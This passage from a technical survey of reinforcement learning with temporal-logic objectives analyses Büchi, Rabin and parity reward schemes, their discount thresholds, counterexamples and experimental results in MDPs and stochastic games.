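The rule can fail even when the gap is 1. Suppose one action leads through ten accepting states into a trap, and the other leads through ten ordinary states to a state that accepts forever. The three quantities are the same as in the gate example, so the rule again gives $U=0.1$ and a discount of 0.95 in ordinary states. With constant rewards, the first action is worth $1-0.9^{10}=0.651$ and the second $0.95^{10}=0.599$, so the learner chooses the action that is certain to fail. This happens because a failing run with $C$ accepting visits and $U=1/C$ is worth $1-(1-1/C)^C$, which is above 0.63 for every $C$.

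The linear rewards fix the problem in this example, because they make the first action worth 0.353 and the second 0.569. A higher discount factor also fixes it. At $\gamma=0.99$, which Shao and Kwiatkowska use in all their main experiments, the second action is worth 0.904 even with constant rewards.

Their optimality theorem has a related weakness. It says that for some cap $U$ and some $\gamma$, every choice of rewards below the cap leads to an optimal policy. This is true as stated, since the theorem allows $\gamma=1$. But for a fixed $\gamma$ below 1, a cap alone is not enough, because all the rewards may be arbitrarily small. A patrol with ordinary steps would then almost always end in a loss, while a gamble that accepts at every step would keep its value. The rewards also need a lower limit that is large compared with $1-\gamma$, which is the ratio condition again. Linear rewards respect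 such a limit better than the theorem requires, since they reach the cap after $K$ visits and stay there.

The experiments broadly agree with this picture. On the gate example, the learner failed to find the best policy when Shao and Kwiatkowska raised $U$ to 0.5 or lowered $\gamma$ to 0.9, while $U=0.01$ or $\gamma=0.995$ caused no such failure. The counter's own contribution is harder to judge because they combine it with a second technique, which updates the estimates for all automaton states after every environment step, as if the automaton had been in each of them. On a slippery 8-by-8 grid, the versions with this technique converged after about 150,000 steps, with or without the counter, while three earlier methods had barely begun to converge after 1.2 million. In a larger office environment, both parts helped. Training converged in 96.8 seconds with the counter alone, 70.2 with the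 other technique alone and 27.5 with both.

Shao's 2025 doctoral thesis, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, repeats the scheme and the parameter rule. It now states explicitly that the theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and explains that a run in a continuous environment might never settle in a recurrent class. It also suggests trying rewards that increase or decrease exponentially with the counter. Decreasing rewards look unpromising for faithfulness because, under the same cap, the largest chance of a win would come from early visits, which failing runs also make. A slow but successful patrol would have ever smaller chances of a win against the same risk of a loss.

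## Parity objectives and one parameter per priority

The schemes described so far start from a Büchi condition, which for many objectives requires a nondeterministic automaton. The first attempt to derive rewards for general omega-regular objectives, by Sadigh and colleagues in 2014, instead used a deterministic automaton with a richer acceptance condition and turned that condition directly into positive and negative rewards. These rewards can lead the learner to a wrong policy however close the discount is to one. A later scheme also uses a deterministic automaton, but gives each priority of a parity condition its own small probability of ending the run. It is faithful once these probabilities are small enough and far enough apart.

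### Rewards from a Rabin condition

A Rabin condition is a list of pairs $(B_1,G_1),\ldots,(B_r,G_r)$ of sets of transitions. A run is accepting if, for at least one pair $(B_i,G_i)$, it takes transitions from $B_i$ only finitely often and transitions from $G_i$ infinitely often. Deterministic automata with this condition recognise every omega-regular language. The Büchi condition is the case with a single pair and $B_1$ empty.

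Sadigh and colleagues built a separate reward function for each pair, with a penalty on $B_i$, a positive reward on $G_i$ and 0 elsewhere. They claimed that if some policy is certain to meet the objective, then the rewards for at least one pair lead the learner to such a policy, provided the discount is close enough to one and the penalty is large enough compared with the reward. Hahn and colleagues analyse this proposal in their 2018 paper.

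The counterexample is a two-by-two grid. In every cell the learner can *rest*, which keeps it there, or *go*, which moves it to the other cell in the same row with probability $p$ and to the other cell in the same column with probability $1-p$. The learner starts in a corner whose row neighbour is $X$ and whose column neighbour is $Y$. The objective is to settle forever in either $X$ or $Y$ without ever entering the opposite corner.

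A learner that goes once and then rests is certain to succeed. But the Rabin condition has one pair for settling in $X$ and another for settling in $Y$, and the rewards come from only one of them. Under the rewards for $X$, resting in $Y$ never earns the positive reward. So a learner that lands in $Y$ goes again, which takes it back to the start with probability $1-p$ and into the forbidden corner with probability $p$. Its probability $x$ of ever reaching $X$ satisfies

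$$x = p + (1-p)^2x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{1}{2-p}.$$

Under the rewards for $Y$, the same calculation gives $1/(1+p)$. At $p=1/2$ both values are 2/3, so whichever pair the designer picks, the learner fails one time in three at a task it could complete with certainty.

A larger penalty does not help, because the designer must pick the pair before knowing which cell the learner will reach. Hahn and colleagues add that a 2015 extension by Hiromoto and Ushio may also miss the best policy. Even with a single pair, if $B_1$ is empty, the rewards only count accepting visits, so the learner may again prefer frequent visits over guaranteed ones.

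### Choosing the pair during the run

One remedy is a Büchi automaton with jumps, which lets the learner pick the pair after it has seen where it landed. Given a deterministic Rabin automaton with $n$ states and $r$ pairs, the construction uses one copy without accepting transitions and one further copy for each pair. The learner may jump at any time from the first copy to copy $i$, which means guessing that no transition from $B_i$ will occur again. In copy $i$, the transitions in $B_i$ lead to a trap and the remaining transitions in $G_i$ are accepting. The result is a limit-deterministic automaton with $n(r+1)+1$ states. In the grid, the learner goes, then jumps to the copy for the cell it has reached, and succeeds with probability 1. The sink or any of the other Büchi schemes can supply the rewards.

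The size grows with the product of $n$ and $r$, and Hahn and colleagues likewise describe this translation as "bi-linear" in their work on alternating automata. They show that translating a Streett condition, the opposite of a Rabin condition, produces a much larger automaton. A Streett condition requires that for every pair, not just one, the run takes transitions from $B_i$ only finitely often or transitions from $G_i$ infinitely often. Such conditions are common in practice, since each strong fairness requirement ("if a client keeps asking, the server keeps answering") adds a pair. A Büchi automaton has to guess which alternative will hold for each pair or keep a record of recent events, and in general its size is exponential in the number of pairs.

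Placing rewards directly on a Streett automaton would not avoid the problem. The best policy for a Streett condition may need extra memory, whereas a policy learned from scalar rewards always takes the same action in a given product state. Hahn and colleagues therefore use alternating automata, which also allow choices that work against the learner. These automata stay small during learning, and only the finished controller needs the extra memory.

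### A chance of stopping at every priority

The other remedy keeps the automaton deterministic and adds no jumps. In the two-discount scheme, a run ends with a win with a small probability at each accepting state, and with a loss with a much smaller probability at every other state. A parity condition allows more than two levels. A transition of priority $k$ ends the run with probability $\varepsilon_k$, with a win if $k$ is even and with a loss if $k$ is odd. The learner receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. All the $\varepsilon_k$ tend to 0, and each one also vanishes relative to the next higher one:

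$$\frac{\varepsilon_k}{\varepsilon_{k+1}}\longrightarrow 0.$$

With only the priorities 1 and 2, this is the two-discount scheme with $\varepsilon_1=1-\gamma$ and $\varepsilon_2=1-\gamma_B$, and Bozkurt and colleagues impose the same requirement on the ratio. Setting $\varepsilon_1=0$ gives the sink construction.

An interpreter can again replace the coin tosses by their average effect. It gives a reward of $\varepsilon_k$ at a transition of even priority and zero at one of odd priority, and multiplies all later rewards by $1-\varepsilon_k$ in both cases. This gives a multi-discounted MDP, where the discount depends on where the run is. Theorists studied such discounts well before reinforcement learning researchers used them. De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar published *Discounting the Future in Systems Theory* in 2003, and Gimbert and Zielonka published *Limits of Multi-Discounted Markov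 Decision Processes* in 2007.

In the example of the robot with the corridor and the dock, the one-state parity automaton for "eventually always $a$" assigns priority 0 to a step that ends at the dock and priority 1 to a step that ends in the corridor. The learner then works with a product that has two states instead of six. It has two positional policies instead of 24, because the robot only has to decide whether to stay at the dock or leave it.

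Suppose $\varepsilon_1=0.01$ and $\varepsilon_0=0.0001$. A robot that moves until it docks and then stays can lose only during failed moves in the corridor, so its value from the corridor is $1/(1+0.25\,\varepsilon_1)$, or about 0.9975. The correct value is 1. If the robot keeps leaving and coming back, each round contains one winning step of priority 0 and on average 1.25 losing steps of priority 1, so its value is about 0.008. The correct value is 0. The robot has no jump to learn, so there is no tie between jumping now and jumping later. But once it stays at the dock, an episode lasts 10,000 steps on average, compared with 100 for the sink construction at $\zeta=0.99$.

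### Why the highest priority decides

Let $x$ be a state in a recurrent class of a fixed positional policy. A round is the stretch of a run between consecutive visits to $x$. A run starting at $x$ ends with a win before returning to $x$ with probability $w$, and with a loss before returning with probability $l$. Each return to $x$ restarts the same process, so the run eventually wins with probability $w/(w+l)$.

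Let $n_k$ be the number of transitions of priority $k$ in a round of the unaltered product. By adding up the chances of a win at each step, we see that $w$ is at most the sum of $\varepsilon_k\,\mathbb{E}[n_k]$ over the even priorities. It is slightly less, because a win at one step requires all earlier tosses in the round to let the run continue. But a round has finite average length and all the tosses rarely end the run, so the relative difference tends to zero along with the largest $\varepsilon_k$. The same holds for $l$ and the odd priorities. If $\mu_k$ is the long-run fraction of steps with priority $k$, then for small $\varepsilon_k$

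$$\frac{w}{w+l}\;\approx\;\frac{\sum_{k\text{ even}}\mu_k\,\varepsilon_k}{\sum_{k}\mu_k\,\varepsilon_k}.$$

The chance of winning is thus the share of the even priorities, with each priority weighted by its frequency and by its $\varepsilon_k$. If the ratios between the $\varepsilon_k$ stayed fixed, the learner would go on trading one priority's frequency against another's. The ordering of the $\varepsilon_k$ prevents this in the limit. Suppose the highest priority $h$ in the class is even. Leaving out the other even priorities can only lower the share, so it is at least

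$$\frac{1}{1+\displaystyle\sum_{j<h,\;j\text{ odd}}\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_h}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon_j}{\varepsilon_h}}.$$

The environment and the policy fix the frequencies, and the ratios $\varepsilon_j/\varepsilon_h$ tend to zero, so the chance of winning tends to 1. If $h$ is odd, wins and losses swap roles in this argument, so the chance of winning tends to 0.

A run may also stop before it settles in a recurrent class. The probability of this is at most the largest $\varepsilon_k$ times the expected number of steps before it settles, so this error also tends to zero. The value of every positional policy therefore tends to its satisfaction probability. Positional policies suffice for parity conditions too, so some choice of the $\varepsilon_k$ makes the scheme faithful, by the same argument as for the two-discount scheme.

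The values must be small and also differ by a large enough factor. Consider a cycle of 100 steps in which one step has priority 2 and the other 99 have priority 1. Repeating this cycle satisfies the objective with certainty. With probabilities $\varepsilon_2=0.01$ and $\varepsilon_1=0.0001$, however, wins have weight 0.01 and losses have weight $99\times 0.0001=0.0099$, so the run wins only about half the time. If $\varepsilon_1$ is one millionth instead, the chance of winning rises to about 0.99.

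### Powers of a single parameter

To avoid choosing every $\varepsilon_k$ separately, a designer can take them all from one number. This is how Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Parity Games*, set up their reduction to reaching a winning sink. In their convention the odd priorities win, so the account here shifts their priorities by one. With priorities 1 to $h$, a transition of priority $k$ leads to a sink with probability

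$$\varepsilon_k=\varepsilon^{\,h+1-k},$$

so the highest priority has probability $\varepsilon$, the next $\varepsilon^2$, and the lowest $\varepsilon^h$. The sink is the winning one for even $k$ and the losing one for odd $k$. With two priorities and $\varepsilon=0.01$, these are the probabilities in the 100-step cycle, and they match the square-root choice in the two-discount scheme.

Their short proof for recurrent classes compares the expected numbers of visits to the states of the class before the run stops, and shows that the ratios between these numbers stay bounded as $\varepsilon$ tends to zero. The odds of winning therefore depend on two polynomials in $\varepsilon$, one with the winning powers and one with the losing powers. One polynomial has only even exponents and the other only odd ones, so their lowest powers differ. As $\varepsilon$ tends to zero, the polynomial containing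 the lowest power dominates, and this power belongs to the highest priority in the class.

They illustrate the result with a chain of two states. In the shifted numbering, state 0 has priority 3, which loses, and state 1 has priority 2, which wins. The run remains in state 0 with probability $m_0$ and in state 1 with probability $m_1$ at each step, and otherwise switches. From state 0 it reaches the winning sink with probability

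$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)(1-m_0)}{1-m_1+\varepsilon(1-m_0)-\varepsilon^2(1-m_0-m_1)}.$$

For $m_0$ and $m_1$ below 1, the run visits both states forever, so the correct value is 0, and the expression tends to 0 as $\varepsilon$ does. But if $m_0=0$ and $m_1=0.99$, each visit to state 0 is followed by 100 steps in state 1 on average, and at $\varepsilon=0.01$ the value is 0.495. This run is certain to fail, yet its value is almost as high as that of the 100-step cycle, which is certain to succeed. With three priorities, the cycle's probabilities become $10^{-4}$ and $10^{-6}$, but their ratio is unchanged, and so is the approximate value of one half. If the stretches of lower priority last twice as long in both cases, the failure has a value of about two thirds and the success about one third, so the learner picks the failure.

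The step from recurrent classes to arbitrary starting states contains a minor mistake. Hahn and colleagues state that the value differs from the satisfaction probability by at most $\varepsilon f$, where $f$ is the expected number of transitions before the run enters a recurrent class. A bound of this form is correct for the sink construction, because its values are exact inside every recurrent class, but the values here are not. If a run enters the 100-step cycle after one transition, then $f=1$ and the bound allows an error of 0.01, but the actual error is about one half. The bound needs another term for the error inside the class. This term also tends to zero, so the theorem still holds.

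### Opponents who react to a guess

Hahn and colleagues (2020) prove the theorem for stochastic games, in which some states belong to a player Max, who wants to satisfy the objective, and the others to a player Min, who wants to prevent it. A state's value is the highest satisfaction probability that Max can guarantee from that state. A stochastic game can model a robot in an environment that someone may be trying to disrupt. An MDP is the special case in which Min has no choices.

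Parity conditions suit games because the complement of a parity condition is also a parity condition. Min wants the highest recurring priority to be odd, and adding one to every priority turns this into an ordinary parity condition. Both players therefore have optimal positional policies, and the argument that relies on there being finitely many policies extends to pairs of policies, one for each player. A Rabin condition lacks this symmetry because its complement is a Streett condition, for which Min may need memory.

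Büchi automata with jumps are unsafe in games because an opponent can see the jump and respond, as an example in the 2020 paper shows. In the first of two states, Min can take a loop of priority 4 or a transition of priority 3 to the second state, which has only a loop of priority 2. The highest priority that recurs forever is always 4 or 2, so Max wins every run.

Now suppose that Max has to guess which even priority will be the highest to recur, as in a Büchi translation. Min takes the loop of priority 4 until Max jumps. If Max has guessed 4, Min leaves, and priority 4 never occurs again. If Max has guessed 2, Min takes the loop of priority 4 once more, which proves the guess wrong. If Max never jumps, the automaton never accepts. Min therefore prevents acceptance with certainty, although every run satisfies the objective. An MDP has no opponent who can react to the guess, so the learner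 can wait until the run has settled before it jumps.

The parity scheme gives Min nothing to react to. In this game, Min's best strategy is to leave at once. That step ends the run with a loss for Max with probability $\varepsilon_3$, and otherwise Max eventually wins, so the value is $1-\varepsilon_3$, close to the correct value of 1. A nondeterministic automaton used in a game must be good for games, which Hahn and colleagues describe as a stronger requirement than being good for MDPs.

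*Learning Optimal Strategies for Temporal Tasks in Stochastic Games* (Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how an opponent changes the best behaviour. A robot's objective is to eventually charge forever. One route takes it safely to the charging station, but an adversary can then keep moving it away, which makes the objective fail. On the other route, it gets stuck at the charger with probability 0.1. The robot should take the second route, because only a stuck robot is sure to go on charging.

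### Long episodes and a tracker for MDPs

A run that visits only the lowest of $h$ priorities continues for $1/\varepsilon^h$ steps on average. At $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is 100 steps for two priorities and a million for six. If a learner needs $\varepsilon=0.01$, the average is a million steps with only three priorities.

For MDPs, Hahn and colleagues offer an alternative that uses only the first power of $\varepsilon$. They run a priority tracker alongside the product. It groups each even priority with the odd one just below it, so 2 goes with 1 and 4 with 3. The tracker starts inactive. At each step it activates with probability $\varepsilon$ and records the group of the current priority. From then on, it moves up whenever a priority from a higher group occurs and never moves down. Each time the even priority of its current group occurs, the run ends in a win with probability $\varepsilon$.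 There is no losing sink, so a failing run may never end by itself and the programmer has to cut it off.

If $\varepsilon$ is small, the tracker probably becomes active only after the run has settled, and soon afterwards it reaches the group of the highest recurring priority. It then eventually signals a win if that priority is even, and never does if it is odd. In effect, a random choice replaces the guess of a Büchi automaton, so the learner no longer has to find out when to jump.

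On the 100-step cycle with priorities 2 and 1, the tracker is exact at every $\varepsilon$, because only one group occurs and only priority 2 can end the run. The powers of $\varepsilon$ gave about one half on this cycle at $\varepsilon=0.01$. The tracker still makes mistakes on other cycles. If one step in 100 has priority 3 and the rest have priority 2, it may wake up among the 2s and declare a win before the next 3. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, this happens with probability 0.41 if the run starts at the priority-3 step. The tracker can also err in the other direction if it wakes up before the run has settled, records a high priority that never recurs, and then waits for it forever.

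In games, the tracker fails for the same reason as the Büchi automaton. If Min keeps taking the priority-4 loop until the tracker becomes active and then leaves it, Max's chance of reaching the winning sink drops from 1 to 0.

### Experiments with games and MDPs

Hahn and colleagues tested the powers of $\varepsilon$ on fourteen games, using minimax Q-learning, a version of Q-learning for two opposing players. A model checker then computed how well Max's learned policy does against the best opponent. In thirteen games the result agreed with the optimal value up to rounding. The exception was a two-robot game with 45,784 states. Learning in that game required $\varepsilon=0.003$ and took about 17 minutes. The learned policy guaranteed success with probability 0.94 on average over three runs, although probability 1 was possible. In the other games $\varepsilon$ was between 0.02 and 0.1. These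 experiments provide little evidence about long hierarchies of priorities, since twelve of the games have only two priorities and the other two have three.

They compared three methods on MDPs: a Büchi automaton with the sink, the powers of $\varepsilon$, and the tracker. They tuned each method's settings for speed, but required the learned policy to be optimal and its estimated success probability to be within 10% of the true one.

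| Model | Product states, Büchi / parity | Number of priorities | Büchi and sink (s) | Powers of $\varepsilon$ (s) | Tracker (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| deferred | 74 / 25 | 2 | 3.63 | 2.73 | 0.52 |
| trafficNtk | 392 / 773 | 3 | 0.45 | 1.87 | 1.88 |
| chocolates | 7,168 / 1,034 | 2 | 1,523.89 | 13.21 | 8.14 |
| shoot1 | 1,175 / 595 | 3 | 0.36 | over 2,000 | 33.26 |
| agridGR2 | 252 / 216 | 6 | 25.59 | 58.26 | 13.97 |

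The Büchi method was more than a hundred times slower than the other two on chocolates. The learner has many opportunities to jump there and must learn to wait, but when it explores at random it seldom waits long enough. On shoot1 the Büchi method was much faster than the other two. Hahn and colleagues report that all three methods found an optimal policy fairly easily on shoot1, but the parity methods needed a very small $\varepsilon$ before their estimates were accurate. A user who only wants the policy could presumably have stopped much earlier. The six priorities of agridGR2 slowed down the method that uses powers of $\varepsilon$, as the episode lengths suggest. Hahn and colleagues claim that the tracker was faster than the powers of $\varepsilon$ in every experiment, but the two took practically the same time on trafficNtk.

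### Separate rewards and discounts for each priority

Bozkurt and colleagues reached parity objectives through their own discounts. In *Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Games with Linear Temporal Logic Objectives* (October 2020), they used Rabin automata in games, with three ordered discounts for a single Rabin pair. Such a pair $(B,G)$ is a parity condition with three priorities: 3 for transitions in $B$, 2 for the remaining transitions in $G$, and 1 for all others. For several pairs they could prove only a lower bound, and they acknowledge in the 2021 paper that the learner may then miss the best policy.

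The 2021 paper therefore replaces the Rabin automaton with a deterministic parity automaton and gives each priority its own reward and discount. Bozkurt and colleagues object that the reduction by Hahn and colleagues needs a number of episodes that grows exponentially with the number of priorities, as the powers of $\varepsilon$ confirm. They propose two ways to keep learning practical with many priorities. The first, lazy colour generation ("colour" means priority), introduces the separate rewards and discounts only when the learner needs them. The second is an approximation for tasks where the controller can eventually focus on a single priority. In their robot navigation studies, both learned faster than earlier methods for games.

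### Exact answers when the model is known

If the transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can respect the order of the priorities without a small parameter. In *Quantitative Analysis of ω-Regular Robust MDPs*, Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) do this for a setting between an MDP and a game, in which an adversary picks the transition probabilities at each step from a known range. For a fixed agent policy, they look for regions where the adversary can keep the run forever and make the highest recurring priority odd. They start with the largest regions in which the adversary can keep the run. If the highest priority in a region is odd, the whole region is lost for the agent. If it is even, they remove the states with that priority and search the rest. A linear program then gives the probability that the run avoids all the lost regions. They improve the agent's policy step by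 step until it is optimal, and prove that both sides have optimal positional policies.

Others have asked how small the stopping probabilities must be for an exact reduction to reachability. The idea of a winning and a losing sink goes back at least to *A reduction from parity games to simple stochastic games* (Chatterjee and Fijalkow, 2011), which applied it to parity games without chance. *A Direct Reduction from Stochastic Parity Games to Simple Stochastic Games* (Berthon, Katoen and Zhou, 2025) extends it to games with chance. Earlier reductions went through games with average and discounted payoffs, and the one by Hahn and colleagues was correct only in the limit.

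In the games that Berthon and colleagues study, the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often decides the winner, so lower priorities have larger stopping probabilities. The paper gives specific values for these probabilities and proves that every optimal policy of the new game is also optimal for parity. The converse can fail because the new game can give different values to policies that are equally good for parity. For example, if two policies are both certain to satisfy the parity objective, the one that meets fewer losing priorities along the way can have the higher value. The probabilities have polynomially many binary digits, so the reduction takes polynomial time, but they are so small that Berthon and colleagues doubt it will be efficient in practice.

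## How close to one the parameter must be

Each reward scheme described so far has a threshold that depends on the environment. For the sink, it is enough that $(1-\zeta)f_{\max}<\delta$. Here $f_{\max}$ is the largest expected number of transient accepting visits under any positional policy, and $\delta$ is the gap in satisfaction probability between the best policies and the next best. In an environment with two dozen states and no probability below one half, $f_{\max}$ can exceed a million.

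### The failing loop at any failure rate

In the earlier example, action $a$ leads to a loop that accepts at every step but fails with probability $\varepsilon$ after each one, and action $b$ succeeds with probability 1/2. Now let $b$ succeed with any probability $p$ strictly between 0 and 1. Its value is $p$ at every $\zeta$, and the value of $a$ is still $(1-\zeta)/(1-\zeta+\varepsilon\zeta)$. The learner therefore prefers $b$ exactly when

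$$\zeta>\frac{1-p}{1-p+p\varepsilon}.$$

For $p=1/2$ the threshold is $1/(1+\varepsilon)$, which gives the earlier value of about 0.9901 at $\varepsilon=0.01$. In the general condition, $f_{\max}=1/\varepsilon$ and $\delta=p$, so it requires $\zeta>1-p\varepsilon$, or $\zeta>0.995$ in the same case. This is closer to one than necessary by a factor of $1/(1-p+p\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the factor is nearly 1 if $b$ rarely succeeds, about 2 at $p=1/2$ and about 9 at $p=0.9$. As $p$ tends to 1, the exact threshold tends to 0, because any $\zeta$ works when $b$ is certain to succeed, but the bound in the general condition tends to 0.99.

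Solving the same inequality for $\varepsilon$ shows that the learner chooses the doomed loop whenever

$$\varepsilon<\frac{(1-p)(1-\zeta)}{p\,\zeta}.$$

With $p=1/2$ and $\zeta=0.99$, any failure rate below about 0.0101 gives the wrong result. With $\zeta=0.999999$, a failure rate just below one in a million still does. For every fixed $\zeta$ below one, some positive $\varepsilon$ gives the wrong result, so no single $\zeta$ works for all MDPs, even if they all share these four states, two actions and possible transitions.

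The reason is that the probability that $a$ satisfies the objective is discontinuous at $\varepsilon=0$. It is 1 at $\varepsilon=0$, where the loop never fails, and 0 at any positive $\varepsilon$. For a fixed $\zeta$, however, the value of $a$ changes continuously with $\varepsilon$, so it stays close to 1 when $\varepsilon$ is small and positive, although the correct value is 0.

### How long a failure can look like a success

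The chance that the run leaves a promising region between consecutive accepting visits determines $f_{\max}$. If this chance is at least $h$ after every accepting visit, and a run that leaves makes no more accepting visits, then $f_{\max}$ is at most $1/h$. Suppose a patrolling robot breaks down for good with probability 0.001 per step. It makes about 1,000 accepting visits before it fails if it accepts at every step, but about ten if it accepts once per round of 100 steps.

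A designer can use this by changing what counts as accepting. Suppose a counter marks only every hundredth accepting step as accepting, both in the failing loop with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and in the state that $b$ can reach. The objective doesn't change, since a run takes infinitely many accepting steps exactly when it completes infinitely many batches of 100. But the loop now has only a 0.37 probability of completing even one batch, so the learner prefers $b$ with $p=1/2$ at every $\zeta$. However, the counter makes the product larger and the reward rarer, and the right batch size again depends on $\varepsilon$.

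The gap $\delta$ is small when two policies nearly tie. Suppose one action succeeds with probability 1/2. A second action does too, but when it fails it gets another chance, and succeeds if a fair coin lands heads 19 times in a row. If each failing run of the first action makes one accepting visit, the learner picks that action until $1-\zeta$ is below about two in a million. This mistake lowers the satisfaction probability by only $2^{-20}$, less than one in a million. Whatever $\delta$ is, the loss is at most $(1-\zeta)f_{\max}$, so a tiny gap matters only to a designer who insists on exact optimality. A large $f_{\max}$ can lead the learner to choose a hopeless policy over a good one.

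The general condition also combines a gap and a visit count that may belong to different policies. It is enough for $(1-\zeta)f^\pi<a^*-a^\pi$ to hold for each suboptimal policy $\pi$ separately. Suppose one suboptimal policy has a gap of 0.001 and averages one transient accepting visit, while another has a gap of 0.5 and averages 1,000. The general condition requires $1-\zeta$ to be below $10^{-6}$. Checking each policy separately gives limits of 0.001 and 0.0005, so any $1-\zeta$ below 0.0005 is enough.

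### Twenty heads in a row

In the failing loop, $f_{\max}$ is large only because $\varepsilon$ is small. A chain of ordinary coin tosses can have the same effect. Suppose the learner tosses a fair coin at every step of a loop, every step is accepting, and the loop ends in a trap as soon as the coin has come up heads $k$ times in a row. Let $E_k$ be the expected number of tosses. The run first needs $k-1$ heads in a row, which takes $E_{k-1}$ tosses on average, and then one more toss, which ends the loop with probability 1/2 and otherwise sends the run back to the beginning. Hence

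$$E_k=E_{k-1}+1+\tfrac12E_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E_k=2E_{k-1}+2=2^{k+1}-2.$$

Getting 20 heads in a row takes 2,097,150 steps on average. The loop is certain to end, so it satisfies the objective with probability 0. Suppose again that the alternative succeeds with probability 1/2. The value of the loop is $1-\mathbb{E}[\zeta^T]$, where $T$ is its length. The standard generating function for runs of heads gives the exact point at which this value drops below 1/2. For large $k$, that point is close to $1-\zeta=2^{-(k+1)}$.

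| Heads in a row that end the loop | States in the MDP | Average length of the loop | $\zeta$ must exceed about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 62 | 0.985 |
| 10 | 13 | 2,046 | 0.9995 |
| 20 | 23 | 2,097,150 | 0.9999995 |
| 30 | 33 | 2,147,483,646 | 0.9999999995 |

With 20 heads, $1-\zeta$ must be below 4.8 in 10 million. The general condition, with $\delta=1/2$, requires 2.4 in 10 million. Each additional state roughly halves the permitted distance between $\zeta$ and one, so that distance shrinks exponentially with the number of states, even though every random transition has probability one half.

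Voloshin and colleagues blame infinite policy classes for bad policies that nobody could tell from optimal ones "until the heat death of the universe", but telling them apart can also take a very long time in a finite MDP. If the loop ends only after 60 heads in a row, the MDP has 63 states, and at one step per second the loop lasts about 73 billion years on average.

### A bound from the size of the model

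The growth is at most exponential if the smallest positive transition probability $p_{\min}$ is fixed. In a product with $n$ states, a run can always reach a recurrent class within $n$ steps, and it does so with probability at least $p_{\min}^n$. It therefore needs at most $1/p_{\min}^n$ blocks of $n$ steps on average before it settles. Since it takes at most one accepting transition per step,

$$f_{\max}\le\frac{n}{p_{\min}^{\,n}}.$$

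For the loop that ends after 20 heads, with $n=23$ and $p_{\min}=1/2$, this gives 193 million, about 92 times the true value.

A bound on $\delta$ needs more than $p_{\min}$, because two policies can come arbitrarily close if the probabilities are arbitrary real numbers. Suppose every transition probability is a multiple of $1/M$ for some whole number $M$. The satisfaction probabilities of a fixed policy solve a system of linear equations, and Cramer's rule writes each of them as a fraction whose denominator is at most $M^n$. Two different fractions of this kind differ by at least $1/M^{2n}$. Since $p_{\min}\ge1/M$, the general condition holds whenever

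$$1-\zeta<\frac{1}{n\,M^{3n}}.$$

For the 20-heads example this is about $7\times10^{-23}$, much smaller than necessary. But writing it takes only about 74 binary digits, and for a fixed $M$ the number of digits grows roughly in proportion to $n$.

### Return times and gaps between priorities

With two discount factors, a policy can also lose value because it succeeds slowly. Let $r$ be the largest expected number of steps between visits to the same accepting state in a recurrent class, $m$ the largest expected number of steps that successful runs need to reach such a state, and $d$ the smallest positive difference between the satisfaction probabilities of two policies. The bounds of Bozkurt and colleagues keep every value within $d/2$ of its satisfaction probability if

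$$1-\gamma_B<\frac{d}{2f_{\max}}\qquad\text{and}\qquad r\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\gamma_B}+m(1-\gamma)<\frac d2.$$

If the term with $m$ is negligible, $1-\gamma$ must be below about $d^2/(4f_{\max}r)$. The gap $d$ is squared because $\gamma_B$ must be close to one and $\gamma$ must be much closer. With $d=0.5$, $f_{\max}=100$ and $r=1{,}000$, $\gamma_B$ must be above 0.9975 and $\gamma$ above about 0.9999994.

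The return time can also be exponential. Suppose a robot makes an accepting visit each time a fair coin comes up heads 20 times in a row, and then starts counting again. It is certain to keep making accepting visits, one every 2,097,150 steps on average. With the sink, its value is correctly 1 at every $\zeta$. With the discounts that Bozkurt and colleagues used, $\gamma_B=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.99999$, the robot's value is about 0.01. In an MDP that contains both this robot and the loop that fails after 20 heads, $f_{\max}$ and $r$ are both about two million, and $1-\gamma$ must be on the order of $10^{-14}$.

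For parity objectives, similar waiting times determine how far apart the stopping probabilities of neighbouring priorities must be. Let $R$ be the largest expected number of steps between occurrences of the highest priority in a recurrent class. Lower priorities can occur about $R$ times as often, so their stopping probabilities must be smaller by a factor of order $R/d$ to have little effect. Each further step down in priority requires another factor of this size. By the same argument as for $f_{\max}$, $R$ can be as large as $n/p_{\min}^n$ but no larger.

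In one example cycle, a step has priority 3 when it completes 20 heads in a row and priority 2 otherwise. The objective fails with certainty, but priority 2 occurs about 2.1 million times as often as priority 3. If $\varepsilon_3$ is 2.1 million times $\varepsilon_2$, the run wins half the time. The ratio must exceed about 208 million for the probability of winning to fall below 0.01. If the values for priorities 1 to 3 are powers of one parameter, this requires $\varepsilon\approx5\times10^{-9}$, and a run that sees only priority 1 then lasts about $9\times10^{24}$ steps on average.

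### Blackwell optimality

The same question arises for ordinary discounted rewards. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor close enough to one. Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has such a policy. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) defines the Blackwell discount factor as the smallest value above which every discount-optimal policy is Blackwell optimal.

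They point out that earlier work often confused the Blackwell discount factor with the discount above which one given policy stays optimal. In their example, a learner chooses once between three actions worth $1$, $6\gamma-8\gamma^2$ and $\frac83\gamma-\frac{16}{9}\gamma^2$ at discount $\gamma$. The first action stays optimal from $\gamma=1/2$ onwards. At $\gamma=3/4$, however, the third action is also worth 1, so a learner may pick it even though it is worse than the first at every nearby discount. The Blackwell discount factor is therefore 3/4. They also prove that, even with only two policies, the optimal choice can switch between them any number of times as the discount rises.

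Such reversals also occur with $\zeta$. Suppose policy $X$ succeeds with probability 0.4 and otherwise fails after one accepting visit. Policy $Y$ succeeds with probability 0.38, fails after two accepting visits with probability 0.42, and fails without any with probability 0.2. The difference between their values is

$$p^X(\zeta)-p^Y(\zeta)=0.2-0.6\,\zeta+0.42\,\zeta^2,$$

which is negative between about 0.53 and 0.90 and positive on both sides. A designer who raises $\zeta$ from 0.5 to 0.7 makes the learner switch from the better policy to the worse one. So finding the right policy at some $\zeta$ doesn't prove that $\zeta$ is above the threshold.

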